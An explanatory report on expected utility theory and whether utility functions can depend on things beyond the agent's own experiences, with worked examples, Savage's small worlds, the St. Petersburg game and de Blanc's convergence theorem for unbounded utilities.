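# Expected utility over possible futures, and whether only your own experiences can count

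## The calculation and the question about its inputs

Expected utility is a score for a plan whose results are uncertain. To calculate it, an agent works out the futures the plan might lead to, gives each one a number, called its utility, and averages those numbers, weighting each by the probability of that future. The standard advice in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, has long been to choose the plan with the highest expected utility. Economists also use expected utility to describe and predict what people choose.

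The advice leaves open what the numbers depend on. The utility of a future might depend only on what the agent would experience in it, such as pleasures and pains. Or it might also depend on things the agent never experiences, such as whether a stranger on another continent survives the winter. Some people hold that the second option is impossible, because an agent can weigh only its own experiences.

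### The formula

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A plan is an action or course of action among which the agent must choose. A future is one complete way things might go after the agent adopts a plan; decision theorists usually say "outcome" or "consequence". A utility function, U, is a rule that gives each future a number, higher for futures the agent prefers. The expected utility of a plan is then

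EU(plan) = Σ P(future given plan) × U(future)

where Σ means "add up over all the futures" and P(future given plan) is the probability of that future if the agent adopts the plan. Decision theorists often read the probabilities as the agent's own degrees of confidence, though the formula works equally well with objective chances.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 for her whether or not it rains, since she stays dry but has to carry it. If she leaves it behind, her utility is 0 if she gets wet and 10 if she stays dry.

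EU(take the umbrella) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave it at home) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take it.

The word "wet" in this example covers many possible futures. In some of them a bridge collapses in another country that afternoon, and in others it stands. They count as one outcome because the walker's utilities do not depend on the bridge. An input is a feature of a future on which its utility depends, and the walker has two inputs, whether she is dry and whether her hands are free. Any two futures that match on both get the same utility, whatever else differs. Whoever lists the outcomes has therefore already decided what counts, usually without saying so.

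### Two senses of "utility"

Utility in this formula measures preference. The walker's 10 for a dry path means that she prefers that walk to the others, not that it will give her ten units of pleasure. The gaps between 0, 5 and 10 show the relative strengths of her preferences. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If another person also assigns 10 to a walk, we cannot conclude that the two want their walks equally without assumptions that the theory itself does not supply.

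The word "utility" once had to do with pleasure, which explains much of the confusion. Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the founding text of utilitarianism, used it for the tendency of a thing to produce happiness or prevent pain. William Stanley Jevons brought that definition into economics in the 1870s. The philosopher John Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, recounts that economists after Jevons stopped using the word for a thing's power to do a person good and began using it for the good itself. Economists were also losing interest in the feelings behind a purchase. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, quotes Irving Fisher, who argued in 1892 that an economist need not ask whether a desire springs from pleasure or from "duty" or "fear". According to the historian of economics Ivan Moscati, preference became the central idea of utility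 analysis between 1900 and 1950, and expected utility theory rose and stabilized between 1945 and 1955. By then a utility function described what someone prefers, whatever their reasons.

The older sense remained in use, however. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome finds that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, often without noticing the switch. He thinks they should never have used it for a person's good, since the words "good" and "wellbeing" were already available.

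By definition, an agent who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between one unit of utility for certain and an even chance of two units or none. If utility is also the agent's good, then one unit of *good* for certain is worth exactly as much to her as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds this substantive claim about risk implausible, because the safe option may well be better for her. Someone who uses "utility" in both senses can end up believing the claim without having argued for it.

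The same shift in meaning can confuse the question about inputs. Anyone who takes "utility" to mean pleasure will think it obvious, because of the word, that only experiences can count. From here on, this report uses "utility" in the preference sense. In that sense, the formula doesn't specify what preferences must be about, so whether only experiences can count has to be argued.

### De Blanc's two diagrams

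In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Peter de Blanc (2009) argued against the view that, because only the state of your mind can drive your decisions, you can only judge between experiences. He called a utility function that fits this view "perception-determined", meaning that it depends only on the perceptual signals a mind receives from the world. He gave pleasure minus pain as an example of such a function, and the number of living humans as an example of one that is not perception-determined.

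The post has two diagrams of an agent calculating the expected utility of a plan. In both, a large box labeled "your mind" stands for the agent now doing the calculating. The agent extrapolates several possible futures (preferably all of them, de Blanc adds), and each contains a small box for the mind the agent would have in that future, labeled "Extrapolated Mind A" and so on. Each future gets a utility, and the weighted average of these utilities is the plan's expected utility.

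The diagrams differ in where the utilities come from. In one, the agent gets the utility of each future from the small box. The agent works out what would happen to them personally, subtracts the pain they would feel from the pleasure, and uses the result as the utility of the whole future. In the other, the agent can base the utility on any feature of the extrapolated future, inside the small box or outside it. De Blanc's examples are how many people there are and how many of them have ice cream cones. The diagrams differ only in where a few arrows start, and one reader thought they were identical until another pointed to the arrows on the left.

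In both cases, the agent does all the extrapolating inside the large box. An agent who counts ice cream cones counts them in a predicted future, and that prediction exists in the agent's present mind. Both methods also use the same futures and probabilities, and average in the same way. They differ only in how they assign a number to each future.

De Blanc's definition is slightly loose because pleasure is not strictly a signal from the world. The same bowl of soup gives more pleasure to a hungry person than to a full one. A broader definition avoids this problem. An *experience-only* utility function gives equal utility to any two futures in which the agent has the same experiences, including sights, sounds, pleasures, pains and beliefs. A *world-based* utility function has at least one input that is not one of the agent's own experiences. Its inputs may also include the agent's experiences,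 as any ordinary person's would.

A little notation makes this exact. Write e(f) for everything the agent experiences in future f. A utility function U is experience-only if there is some function V such that

U(f) = V(e(f)) for every future f.

Knowing the agent's experiences in f is then enough to compute f's utility. Two futures, f and g, form a *matched pair* if the agent's experiences are the same in both, so that e(f) = e(g), but the futures differ in some other way. An experience-only function gives both futures the same utility in every matched pair, while a world-based function gives them different utilities in at least one.

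Suppose a woman can post a course of medicine to a sick stranger abroad, but will never learn whether it arrived. She puts the probability that it would arrive at 0.8. The stranger will live if it arrives and die otherwise. Posting it would take her a tedious afternoon. If she posts it, her own experiences will be the same whether the stranger lives or dies.

Suppose the afternoon counts for −1 and the experiences of staying at home count for 0. An experience-only utility function then assigns −1 to both futures that follow posting.

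EU(post) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

EU(keep) = 0

Now add a world-based input, worth 10 if the stranger lives.

EU(post) = 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7

EU(keep) = 0

The recommendation reverses, although the futures and their probabilities have not changed. If the woman would feel enough pleasure at having posted the parcel to outweigh the afternoon, the experience-only function would recommend posting too. But that pleasure would raise both −1s by the same amount, because she would feel it whether or not the parcel arrived.

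This distinction is different from the one between selfish and unselfish people, though the two are easily confused. Adam Smith, in a passage that McFadden quotes, wrote that the happiness of others is necessary to a man "though he derives nothing from it, except the pleasure of seeing it". A man who cared only about that pleasure would have an experience-only utility function and could still be kind all his life, though a convincing false report of his neighbour's happiness would satisfy him as much as the real thing. Someone who wants a rival's reputation to collapse after both of them are dead has a world-based utility function, but that wish is not generous. Experience-only functions need not be about pleasure. One reader of de Blanc's post suggested an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it perceives in its field of vision.

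### Three questions that run together

Someone who says "in the end you only care about your own experiences" could mean any of three claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

One question is what a utility function may take as input. This is a question about the formula and about consistency, so the answer depends on what expected utility theory requires of preferences, and facts about human motives are irrelevant. The main requirements are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which are conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries (sets of futures with a probability attached to each). De Blanc's reply to the argument he attacks mostly answers this question, which is only about what is permitted. The fact that a utility function may take ice cream cones as an input doesn't give anyone a reason to care about them.

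What people's choices in fact depend on is a question for psychology. *Psychological hedonism* is the claim that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* describes a similar view, *psychological egoism*, which holds that each of us will pursue only our own wellbeing. The two views coincide if wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. A proposal by the economist Amartya Sen, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conflicts with both. Sen suggests that a person has several rankings at once. One covers narrow self-interest. Another adds sympathy, such as the distress of watching someone else suffer, which is still the person's own experience. A further ranking covers the person's commitments, which may require acting against self-interest even when self-interest includes sympathy.

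People may not maximize expected utility at all. The theory predicts choices badly in many real situations, and a reader of de Blanc's post objected on roughly this ground, complaining that it did not properly separate how human utility works from how it should work. Even if human choices fit no utility function, we can still ask directly whether they respond to things outside the chooser's experience.

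The remaining claim is about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. *Hedonism about well-being* is the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for that person. What benefits a person is a separate matter from what she prefers. Broome (1999) gives an example in *Ethics out of Economics*. He brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day, so in the economist's sense he prefers thorough brushing to a quick swish. His dentist has begun to hint that this wears the teeth out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers the option that is worse for him.

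His preference rests on a mistake, but people can also prefer what is worse for them when they know all the facts. Suppose a father would rather die than let his child die. He may be a hedonist about well-being, and may agree that the future in which he dies is much worse *for him*. He still prefers that future, so his utility function, which records his preferences, assigns it the higher number. A psychological hedonist would reply that some pleasure or relief of the father's own must be behind the preference. That is a claim about his motives, so it would need evidence about fathers, which no definition of well-being could supply.

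Bentham is partly responsible for the habit of treating these three questions as one. His book opens by calling pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters", and he says they determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. He also equates a person's interest with the sum of their pleasures minus their pains. Someone who accepts all of this has little reason to separate the three questions, but doubting any part of it makes that necessary.

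## Calculating the expected utility of a plan, step by step

A man has saved enough money for a week by the sea. The same money would pay for a stranger's operation in another country, through a charity that never tells donors what happened to the patient. He wants to know whether taking the holiday or donating has the higher expected utility.

To find out which plan has the highest expected utility, a person lists his plans and the futures each might lead to, and gives each future a probability assuming he adopts the plan. He decides which features of those futures matter to him and scores the futures by those features. He then averages the scores for each plan, weighted by their probabilities, which is the only mechanical step. Finally, he changes the numbers he trusts least and checks whether the same plan still has the highest average.

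### Plans, futures and probabilities

Only plans on the list can be chosen. The list should usually include doing nothing, as Poole and Mackworth (2023) remind their students in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*. Suppose the man likes the idea of leaving the money in the bank less than either plan, and he can't borrow enough to do both.

Deciding how finely to describe the futures is harder. In her survey chapter *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description is too thin if it leaves out some circumstance that would change how much the agent prefers the outcome. Her example is a decision about living on a boat for a year. The description "life on a boat, no storm damage" is too thin because it covers both years in which her money lasts and years in which it runs out, and she cares which she gets.

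Anyone who followed this rule to the end would have an enormous table. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory set the standard way of laying out decisions, called the full version a "grand world" problem. Real people merge many futures and solve a "small world" problem instead. On Joyce's view that is rational to the extent that they have good reason to think the full table would give the same answer. (Leaving futures out altogether is a different risk, which the next section takes up.)

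The man settles on six futures. If he donates, the stranger lives or dies. If he goes to the sea, the week is fine or wet, and in either case the stranger lives or dies. He puts the stranger's chance of living at 0.6 if he pays for the operation and 0.1 if he doesn't, and the chance of a fine week at 0.7. The weather at the resort doesn't affect whether the stranger lives, so he can multiply the two probabilities. A fine week in which the stranger lives has probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

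Decision theorists disagree about what "given the plan" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an evidential reading, on which adopting the plan counts as evidence about the world, from a causal one, on which only what the plan would bring about counts. The two readings lead to different choices in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on what she expected the agent to choose. Nobody has predicted what this man will do, and he can use 0.6 and 0.1 on both readings.

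### Setting utilities by gambles

Choosing between plans requires knowing how much better one future is than another, as well as their order. In a variation on the umbrella example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy changes the walker's utilities for carrying the umbrella, getting wet and staying dry without it from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, without changing their order. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The only changes that can never affect which plan has the highest expected utility are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same number to every utility.

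An agent can use gambles to measure how much better one future is than another. Poole and Mackworth give the best future a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To score any other future, the agent finds the probability u at which a gamble that yields the best future with probability u and the worst with probability 1 − u is exactly as good as having that future for certain. That u is the future's utility. Lecture slides hosted by NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe adjusting the probability until the person is indifferent between the two options.

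The man can start with his own week, holding the stranger's fate fixed. A fine week by the sea is best for him, and a week at home after donating is worst, though he would take some satisfaction in it. Suppose he is indifferent between a wet week by the sea and a gamble with one chance in six of the fine week and five in six of the week at home. If the week at home scores 0 and the fine week 1, the wet week scores 1/6. To avoid fractions, he multiplies each score by 6, then adds 4. The week at home now scores 4, the wet week 5 and the fine week 10.

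The stranger's life needs a score on the same scale. Call it w, the amount that the stranger's survival adds to the utility of a future. The man compares two prospects:

- for certain, a week at home and the stranger lives, with utility 4 + w;
- a gamble with probability p of a fine week and the stranger living (10 + w), and otherwise a week at home and the stranger dying (4).

If he is indifferent, then 4 + w = p(10 + w) + (1 − p) × 4, which simplifies to

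w = 6p / (1 − p)

He says he would want p to be about 0.77 before he risked the stranger's life for a better week, which makes w about 20.

The man's 20 is one of the doubtful numbers, and nobody should put much trust in its exact value. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of slides, describes getting people to rank a few outcomes as easy, but getting numerical utilities from them as something of an "art form". Health economists, who measure utilities professionally, have the same trouble. According to *Setting Dead at Zero* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2018), whether a severe illness is rated better or worse than being dead depends on the method of measurement.

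### When separate scores may be added

The man added w to the score for his week, which assumes that the stranger's survival is worth the same to him however that week goes. Assumptions like this are often false. Poole and Mackworth call two features *substitutes* if having both is worth less than the sum of their separate values, and *complements* if it is worth more. For example, six-hour excursions to the north and to the south on the same day of a holiday are substitutes, while an outward trip and the return trip are complements.

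According to the University of Toronto slides, an agent's utilities are a sum of scores for separate features if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature, taken alone, the same probabilities. Suppose a coin decides the man's week and the stranger's fate. In the first lottery, heads brings a fine week and the stranger lives, while tails brings a wet week and the stranger dies. The second has the same weather, but the stranger dies on heads and lives on tails. Both lotteries give an even chance of a fine week and an even chance that the stranger lives. If the man is indifferent here and in all similar cases, he can add the separate scores. If he prefers the second lottery because it guarantees one good outcome, he needs an extra term for the two features together, which is negative here because they are substitutes.

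One can also look for additivity without gambles. Wolfgang Schwarz explains how in *Separability*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, with the example of someone looking for a flat. She prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach if both cost £500 a month, but prefers the flat by the beach if both cost £400. No sum of scores for size, location and price can fit these preferences, because the price adds the same amount to both sides of each comparison. Her preferences are therefore not *strongly separable*, which would require that when two options share some features, their ranking never depends on what those shared features are.

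Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a sum of scores can reproduce a complete and transitive ranking over three or more features that matter if and only if the ranking is strongly separable (setting aside a technical condition for infinitely many combinations). The man's futures have only two features, so they require a different condition, double cancellation. Let (a, b) be a future with week a and fate b. If (a₁, b₁) is at least as good as (a₂, b₂), and (a₂, b₃) is at least as good as (a₃, b₁), then (a₁, b₃) must be at least as good as (a₃, b₂). Any ranking by a sum of scores meets this condition, because the scores for a₂ and b₁ cancel when the two inequalities are added.

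Debreu's result is about rankings of outcomes that are certain, and a sum that ranks those correctly may still misrank gambles. Suppose an agent's true utilities are 9 for having two good things, 3 for having either one and 1 for having neither. Scoring one point per good thing ranks these futures correctly. But an even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 5, while having one good thing for certain has a utility of 3, and the point system scores these two options equally. An agent that plans to average the sum over possible futures therefore needs the test with lotteries.

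It is worth checking whether a plan's outcomes can be valued by adding up a score for each feature, because this saves so much work. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, each of which might need its own utility, whereas a sum needs at most 20 scores. Schwarz suggests that if adding fails, the list of features has probably left out something the agent wants. For example, someone who prefers steady pleasure to ups and downs cannot score each day separately, because she also wants steadiness, which is not on her list.

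### The average, and what it takes to reverse it

If the man's preferences pass the test, his six futures look like this, first with an experience-only utility function and then with a world-based one that adds 20 if the stranger lives.

| Plan | Future | Probability given the plan | Experience-only utility | World-based utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | Stranger lives | 0.60 | 4 | 24 |
| Donate | Stranger dies | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
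| Holiday | Fine week, stranger lives | 0.07 | 10 | 30 |
| Holiday | Fine week, stranger dies | 0.63 | 10 | 10 |
| Holiday | Wet week, stranger lives | 0.03 | 5 | 25 |
| Holiday | Wet week, stranger dies | 0.27 | 5 | 5 |

With the experience-only function:

EU(donate) = 4

EU(holiday) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5

With the world-based function:

EU(donate) = 4 + 0.6 × 20 = 16

EU(holiday) = 8.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.5

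He should take the holiday if only his own experiences count, and donate if the stranger's life counts for 20.

The two calculations also required different research. The first didn't use the 0.6 or the 0.1, so the man could have merged the six futures into three (a week at home, a fine week, a wet week) and had no reason to read the charity's annual report. The result would still be 8.5 to 4 if the operation always worked or never did. For the second calculation, he had to estimate the chance that an operation he will never see would work.

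So the inputs determine which facts an agent has to predict. A man who changes his mind about what counts may have to predict more, because rescoring his three merged futures would not be enough. If the charity wrote to its donors, the experience-only calculation would also need the survival rate, but only to predict whether he would get a happy or a sad letter.

If we replace the 20 with an unknown score w, donating scores 4 + 0.6w and the holiday scores 8.5 + 0.1w. These are equal when 0.5w = 4.5, so w = 9. He should donate if w is above 9 and go to the sea if it is below 9. In general, the break-even score for a choice like this is the amount the agent loses in other scores by choosing the plan, here 4.5, divided by how much the plan raises the probability of the thing he cares about, here 0.5.

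The man therefore doesn't need to know whether his w is 20 or 15, only whether it is above 9. In the gamble he used to set w, a value of 9 corresponds to p = 0.6. That gamble gives him a 60 percent chance of a fine week with the stranger alive and a 40 percent chance of staying at home with the stranger dead. If he would rather have a certain week at home with the stranger alive, his w is above 9.

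We can vary the other numbers in the same way. With w at 20, donating stays ahead until the stranger's chance of living with the operation falls below 0.325. The weather cannot change the result, because even certain sunshine would raise the holiday's expected utility only to 12. But if the stranger had a 0.5 chance of living without the man's money, perhaps because another donor was likely to pay, the donation would add only 0.1 to that chance, and w would have to exceed 45 for donating to come out ahead. Finding out what happens to patients whose donors back out would therefore help him more than any weather forecast.

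If he didn't trust the probabilities at all, he would have to use a cruder rule, such as choosing the plan whose worst future is least bad. The University of Toronto slides call this rule "very pessimistic". He would then go to the sea, because a wet week with the stranger dead scores 5 and a week at home with the stranger dead scores 4. This choice doesn't depend on how much more likely the stranger is to live if he donates.

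### Errors and which way they push

Counting one feature twice favours whichever plan does better on it. Suppose the man's true w is 6. The holiday then has the higher expected utility, 9.1 to 7.6. But he has written down "the stranger lives" and "the operation saves a life" as separate entries, each worth 6. For the donation these describe the same event, and if he credits both entries whenever the stranger lives, he is using a weight of 12. Donating then comes out ahead, 11.2 to 9.7. Counting a bad feature twice would make him avoid a plan too strongly. He can check for double counting by trying to imagine one entry changing while the other stays fixed. If he can't, both entries describe the same feature.

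He can count both his own satisfaction at having donated and the stranger's survival without double counting. They are different features, because he will feel the satisfaction whether or not the stranger lives. But the 4 for his week at home already includes "the warm feeling of giving", so adding a bonus for it would count it twice.

Another error is to use the same probabilities whether or not the plan is chosen. In Thoma's boat example, a year living aboard has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has a utility of 100. At even odds, the year aboard has an expected utility of 110, so it is better than staying at home. But suppose that choosing to live aboard makes the boat more likely to be seaworthy. The even odds are an average over both choices, so using them understates the expected utility of living aboard.

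This error makes the donor's comparison useless. If he thinks he is equally likely to donate or not, his overall probability that the stranger lives is 0.35. Using that figure for both plans, he gets 4 + 0.35w for donating and 8.5 + 0.35w for the holiday, so the holiday wins by 4.5 however much he cares about the stranger. The mistake always undervalues plans that make something good more likely and overvalues plans that make it less likely. Savage avoided it by describing the background conditions so that the choice doesn't affect their probabilities, for example "the stranger would survive with the operation and die without it".

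Death causes a subtler problem. The zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, so a future in which the agent dies early shouldn't score 0 just because it contains few experiences or none. Suppose a good week of climbing scores 10 and a week at home 8, and the climb carries a 0.1 risk of dying on the first morning. If death scores 0, climbing has the higher expected utility, 9 to 8. If we then add 20 to every score except death's, climbing gets 0.9 × 30 = 27 and staying at home gets 28, so the ranking reverses. Adding 20 to death's score too would have preserved the ranking.

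Martin, Everitt and Hutter found the same effect in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which studies a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward. In this model, the probabilities of what the agent perceives next can add up to less than one, and they interpret the shortfall as a chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a chance of entering a state of zero reward that the agent never leaves. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst thing that can happen to the agent. If they run from −1 to 0, death is the best, and the agent will take an action that kills it for certain whenever one is available. Leaving death unscored counts it as zero, which exaggerates the fear of death or removes it, depending on whether the scores for living are above or below zero. Scoring death with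 a gamble, like any other future, avoids this problem.

Health economists do set death at zero on purpose. They measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years, multiplying each year of life by a score that is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Suppose one treatment raises ten years of a patient's life from 0.5 to 0.7, and another gives a dying patient four more years at 0.5. Each adds 2 quality-adjusted life years. If every living state scored 0.2 more while being dead stayed at 0, the first treatment would still add 2, but the second would add 2.8. The score for being dead, relative to the other scores, therefore determines the relative importance of life-saving and life-improving treatments, according to Radboudumc (2018), the Dutch medical centre where Roudijk and colleagues did their work.

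Roudijk and colleagues conclude that dead should be 0 in such models. *Drop Dead* (2020), from the Office of Health Economics, argues that neither utility theory nor cost-effectiveness analysis requires this. It is right about utility theory, which allows any future to be assigned 0. But when a model multiplies scores by years lived, the years after death add nothing, so the scores of living states have to be measured from dead as 0. Some scales don't attempt this. *Happy with Your Capabilities* scores living states from the worst to the best that its questionnaire can describe, and says it is unclear where being dead would fall. Such a scale can compare two ways of living, but it cannot weigh either of them against a risk of death.

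A man with a world-based utility function has a further reason not to assign 0 to every future in which he dies. If he gives his own death a score of d, a future in which he dies and the stranger lives gets d + 20.

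## How many futures to consider, and when the average does not exist

The man choosing between the sea and the charity listed six futures. He left out those in which his train crashes, the charity turns out to be a fraud, or the stranger recovers and later kills someone. De Blanc's method in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* would ideally include every possible future, but nobody can do that, because even thirty yes-or-no facts about the coming week can combine in more than a billion ways.

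### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) takes the proverb "Look before you leap" to its limit. Someone who fully obeyed it would compare every possible policy for the rest of his life, in its smallest details and against every way the world might be, and settle on one today. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, and adds that we can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. So people have to work with small worlds that they can survey completely before choosing. Savage can't give exact rules for selecting one and considers it a matter of judgment and experience.

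Even the outcomes that look certain in a small world leave some things uncertain. Savage imagines Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible, or keep his thousand dollars. How much Jones would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money. So the utility he gives to "convertible" is already an average over futures he hasn't written down.

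This can distort his probabilities. Suppose a convertible is worth 3 to Jones in a warm summer and 1 in a cold one, and he thinks the two equally likely. A ticket that wins him a convertible if the summer is warm is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him, and a ticket that wins if it is cold is worth 0.5. Anyone who assumed that the prize had the same value in both cases would infer that Jones puts the probability of a warm summer at 0.75. The tickets would still be ranked correctly, because 0.75 times the convertible's average value of 2 is also 1.5, but the error would matter if Jones used 0.75 to decide how much heating oil to buy. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give wrong probabilities in this way. He thought the danger was remote but admitted he had no practical test for it.

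Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's followers have forgotten the restriction to small worlds. He calls any use of the theory outside a small world "utterly ridiculous", which goes further than Savage's remark about planning a whole life. But he has a good reason. The theory works if the agent has considered in advance how each piece of news would change her opinions. In a large world, something she never considered may happen, and then she can't work out what to think from her old probabilities. Binmore says nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. He also says that a game is a small world almost by definition, but Savage's example of chess suggests otherwise, since a problem with clear rules can still be too large to survey.

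### What leaving futures out can cost

The agent can at least limit the damage. Suppose the utilities of all a plan's futures, listed or not, lie within a range of width R, and the unlisted futures have total probability ε. The agent averages the listed futures and divides by 1 − ε, so that their weights add up to one. Call the result L, and call the average utility of the missing futures M. Then

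EU = (1 − ε)L + εM

and the error is EU − L = ε(M − L). Since L and M both lie within the range, they differ by at most R, so the error is at most εR.

With his world-based function, the man scored donating at 16 and the holiday at 10.5, and his utilities ran from 4 to 30. If the futures he left out also lie in that range, R is 26, and leaving out 5 percent of the probability shifts each average by at most 1.3. Donating still scores higher even if the two errors are in opposite directions, because together they can reduce the gap of 5.5 by at most 2.6.

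But people often overlook futures that are both unlikely and extreme. If one of them is a fatal crash that he scores at −1,000, R becomes 1,030, and the same 5 percent could shift an average by up to 51.5. The bound would then guarantee his ranking only if ε were below 5.5 / 2,060, or about 0.27 percent.

He doesn't have to keep listing futures until ε is that small. If the missing futures are equally likely and equally bad under both plans, they shrink the gap slightly but cannot change which plan scores higher. He should look first for futures that one plan makes more likely, such as a crash on the coast road. He can group the rest as "anything else" and score that entry twice, once with the best utility he thinks possible and once with the worst.

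All of this requires a finite R. If utilities have no upper limit, a small ε does not guarantee a small error in the average. A missing future with a probability of one in a million adds 1,000 to the average if its utility is a billion, and a million if its utility is a trillion.

### The St. Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, which has probability 2^-k, the player receives 2^k units of utility.

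EU = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each future adds 1 to the average. A player who lists the first 20 futures leaves out about a millionth of the probability and gets an average of about 20. Twenty more futures reduce the missing probability to about a trillionth and raise the average to 40. The total eventually passes every finite number, so no finite average exists. If the even-numbered tosses brought losses instead of gains, the running total would alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and the average would be neither finite nor infinite.

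The original game paid money. Nicholas Bernoulli publicized it, and his cousin Daniel tried to solve it in a paper for a St. Petersburg journal, from which the game takes its name. Savage considers an entry fee of $128. The player then has 1 chance in 64 of at least breaking even and otherwise loses at least $64. Few people would pay the fee, although the expected winnings are infinite.

Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have, and he proposed the logarithm of money as its utility. In logarithms to base 2, a prize of 2^k dollars has utility k. The expected utility of the game is then only 2, the same as that of four dollars (ignoring what the player already owns). But with larger prizes the problem returns. If the game pays 2^(2^k) dollars, the logarithms are 2^k and the average is infinite again. Gabriel Cramer's solution, in a letter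 that predates Bernoulli's paper, has lasted better. He concluded that the utility of money must have an upper limit, and Savage agreed.

### De Blanc's convergence theorem

No casino could pay such prizes, so the game may seem harmless. But de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for one kind of ideal reasoner the same trouble affects every untried action. His agent sends a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. De Blanc assumes that:

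- the agent gives some probability to every computable function (one that a computer program can calculate) that fits the results so far;
- these probabilities don't shrink too fast, because a computable rule sets a positive minimum for each program in a numbered list of all programs;
- the agent's utilities, which depend on the number it gets back, have no limit in size, and are always at least as large in size as some unbounded computable function.

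The expected utility of any untried input then fails to converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(x) be the largest number that any program up to number x in the list produces from the untried input. B is related to the "Busy Beaver" numbers, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. De Blanc takes a program that produces a huge number N and builds a new hypothesis from it. The new hypothesis repeats the known results for inputs already tried, and for any other input it runs the old program to get N, then searches for an output whose utility is at least N in absolute value. This hypothesis fits all the evidence, so the agent must give it at least the minimum probability.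 One divided by that minimum grows no faster than some computable function, while the largest values of N grow as fast as B. So probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many hypotheses, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a simpler explanation. A program can pick a utility at random, as in the St. Petersburg game, and then search for an outcome at least that good. An agent that gives every program some probability therefore gives some probability to already being in a St. Petersburg game.

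In this theorem the agent cares only about what the environment sends back. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act and perceive forever and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. If such a utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is infinite or undefined. De Blanc says that basing utility only on perceptions is perhaps his most questionable assumption philosophically, and compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family.

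So restricting the inputs to perceptions doesn't make the average exist, and neither does dropping the restriction guarantee that it will. De Blanc notes that his proof would no longer apply without the restriction, and convergence would depend on the particular function. An agent who valued each additional human life equally could still face a St. Petersburg game with lives as prizes. De Blanc also suggests considering fewer hypotheses, or using certain utility functions that no program can calculate, but thinks a bounded function may be simplest.

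The theorem is of little direct relevance to the man with six futures, because he doesn't spread his confidence over all computable functions. It matters for idealized reasoners such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and for anyone who thinks people should try to reason like them.

### Whether a finite brain helps

Someone who counts only pleasure might reply that a brain is finite and can feel only a limited amount of it. De Blanc himself suspected, though he cited no source, that brains record joy and pain with something like tally marks and so cannot record very large amounts of either.

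However, a limit on pleasure at any one moment doesn't limit the total over a lifetime. If a good year is worth 1 and the agent gives probability 2^-k to living 2^k good years, her expected utility diverges just as before. She would also need a limit on how long she might live, or a rule that later years count for less. If each year counts 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless life is worth at most 100.

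She would also have to be certain of these limits. A comment on *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* points out that the part of the universe our actions can affect may well be finite, but unless we can name a size that we are completely sure it doesn't exceed, we can still construct a prospect like the St. Petersburg game. Similarly, if a person gives some probability to technologies that would enlarge her brain, her expected pleasure is finite only if the probabilities shrink fast enough as the pleasures grow.

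Even if the reply works, it gives experience-only functions no advantage, because a planet can hold only so many people, just as a brain can hold only so much pleasure. A cap in the utility function itself is more reliable than either limit, because it holds whatever the facts about brains and planets are.

### Bounded utility and its critics

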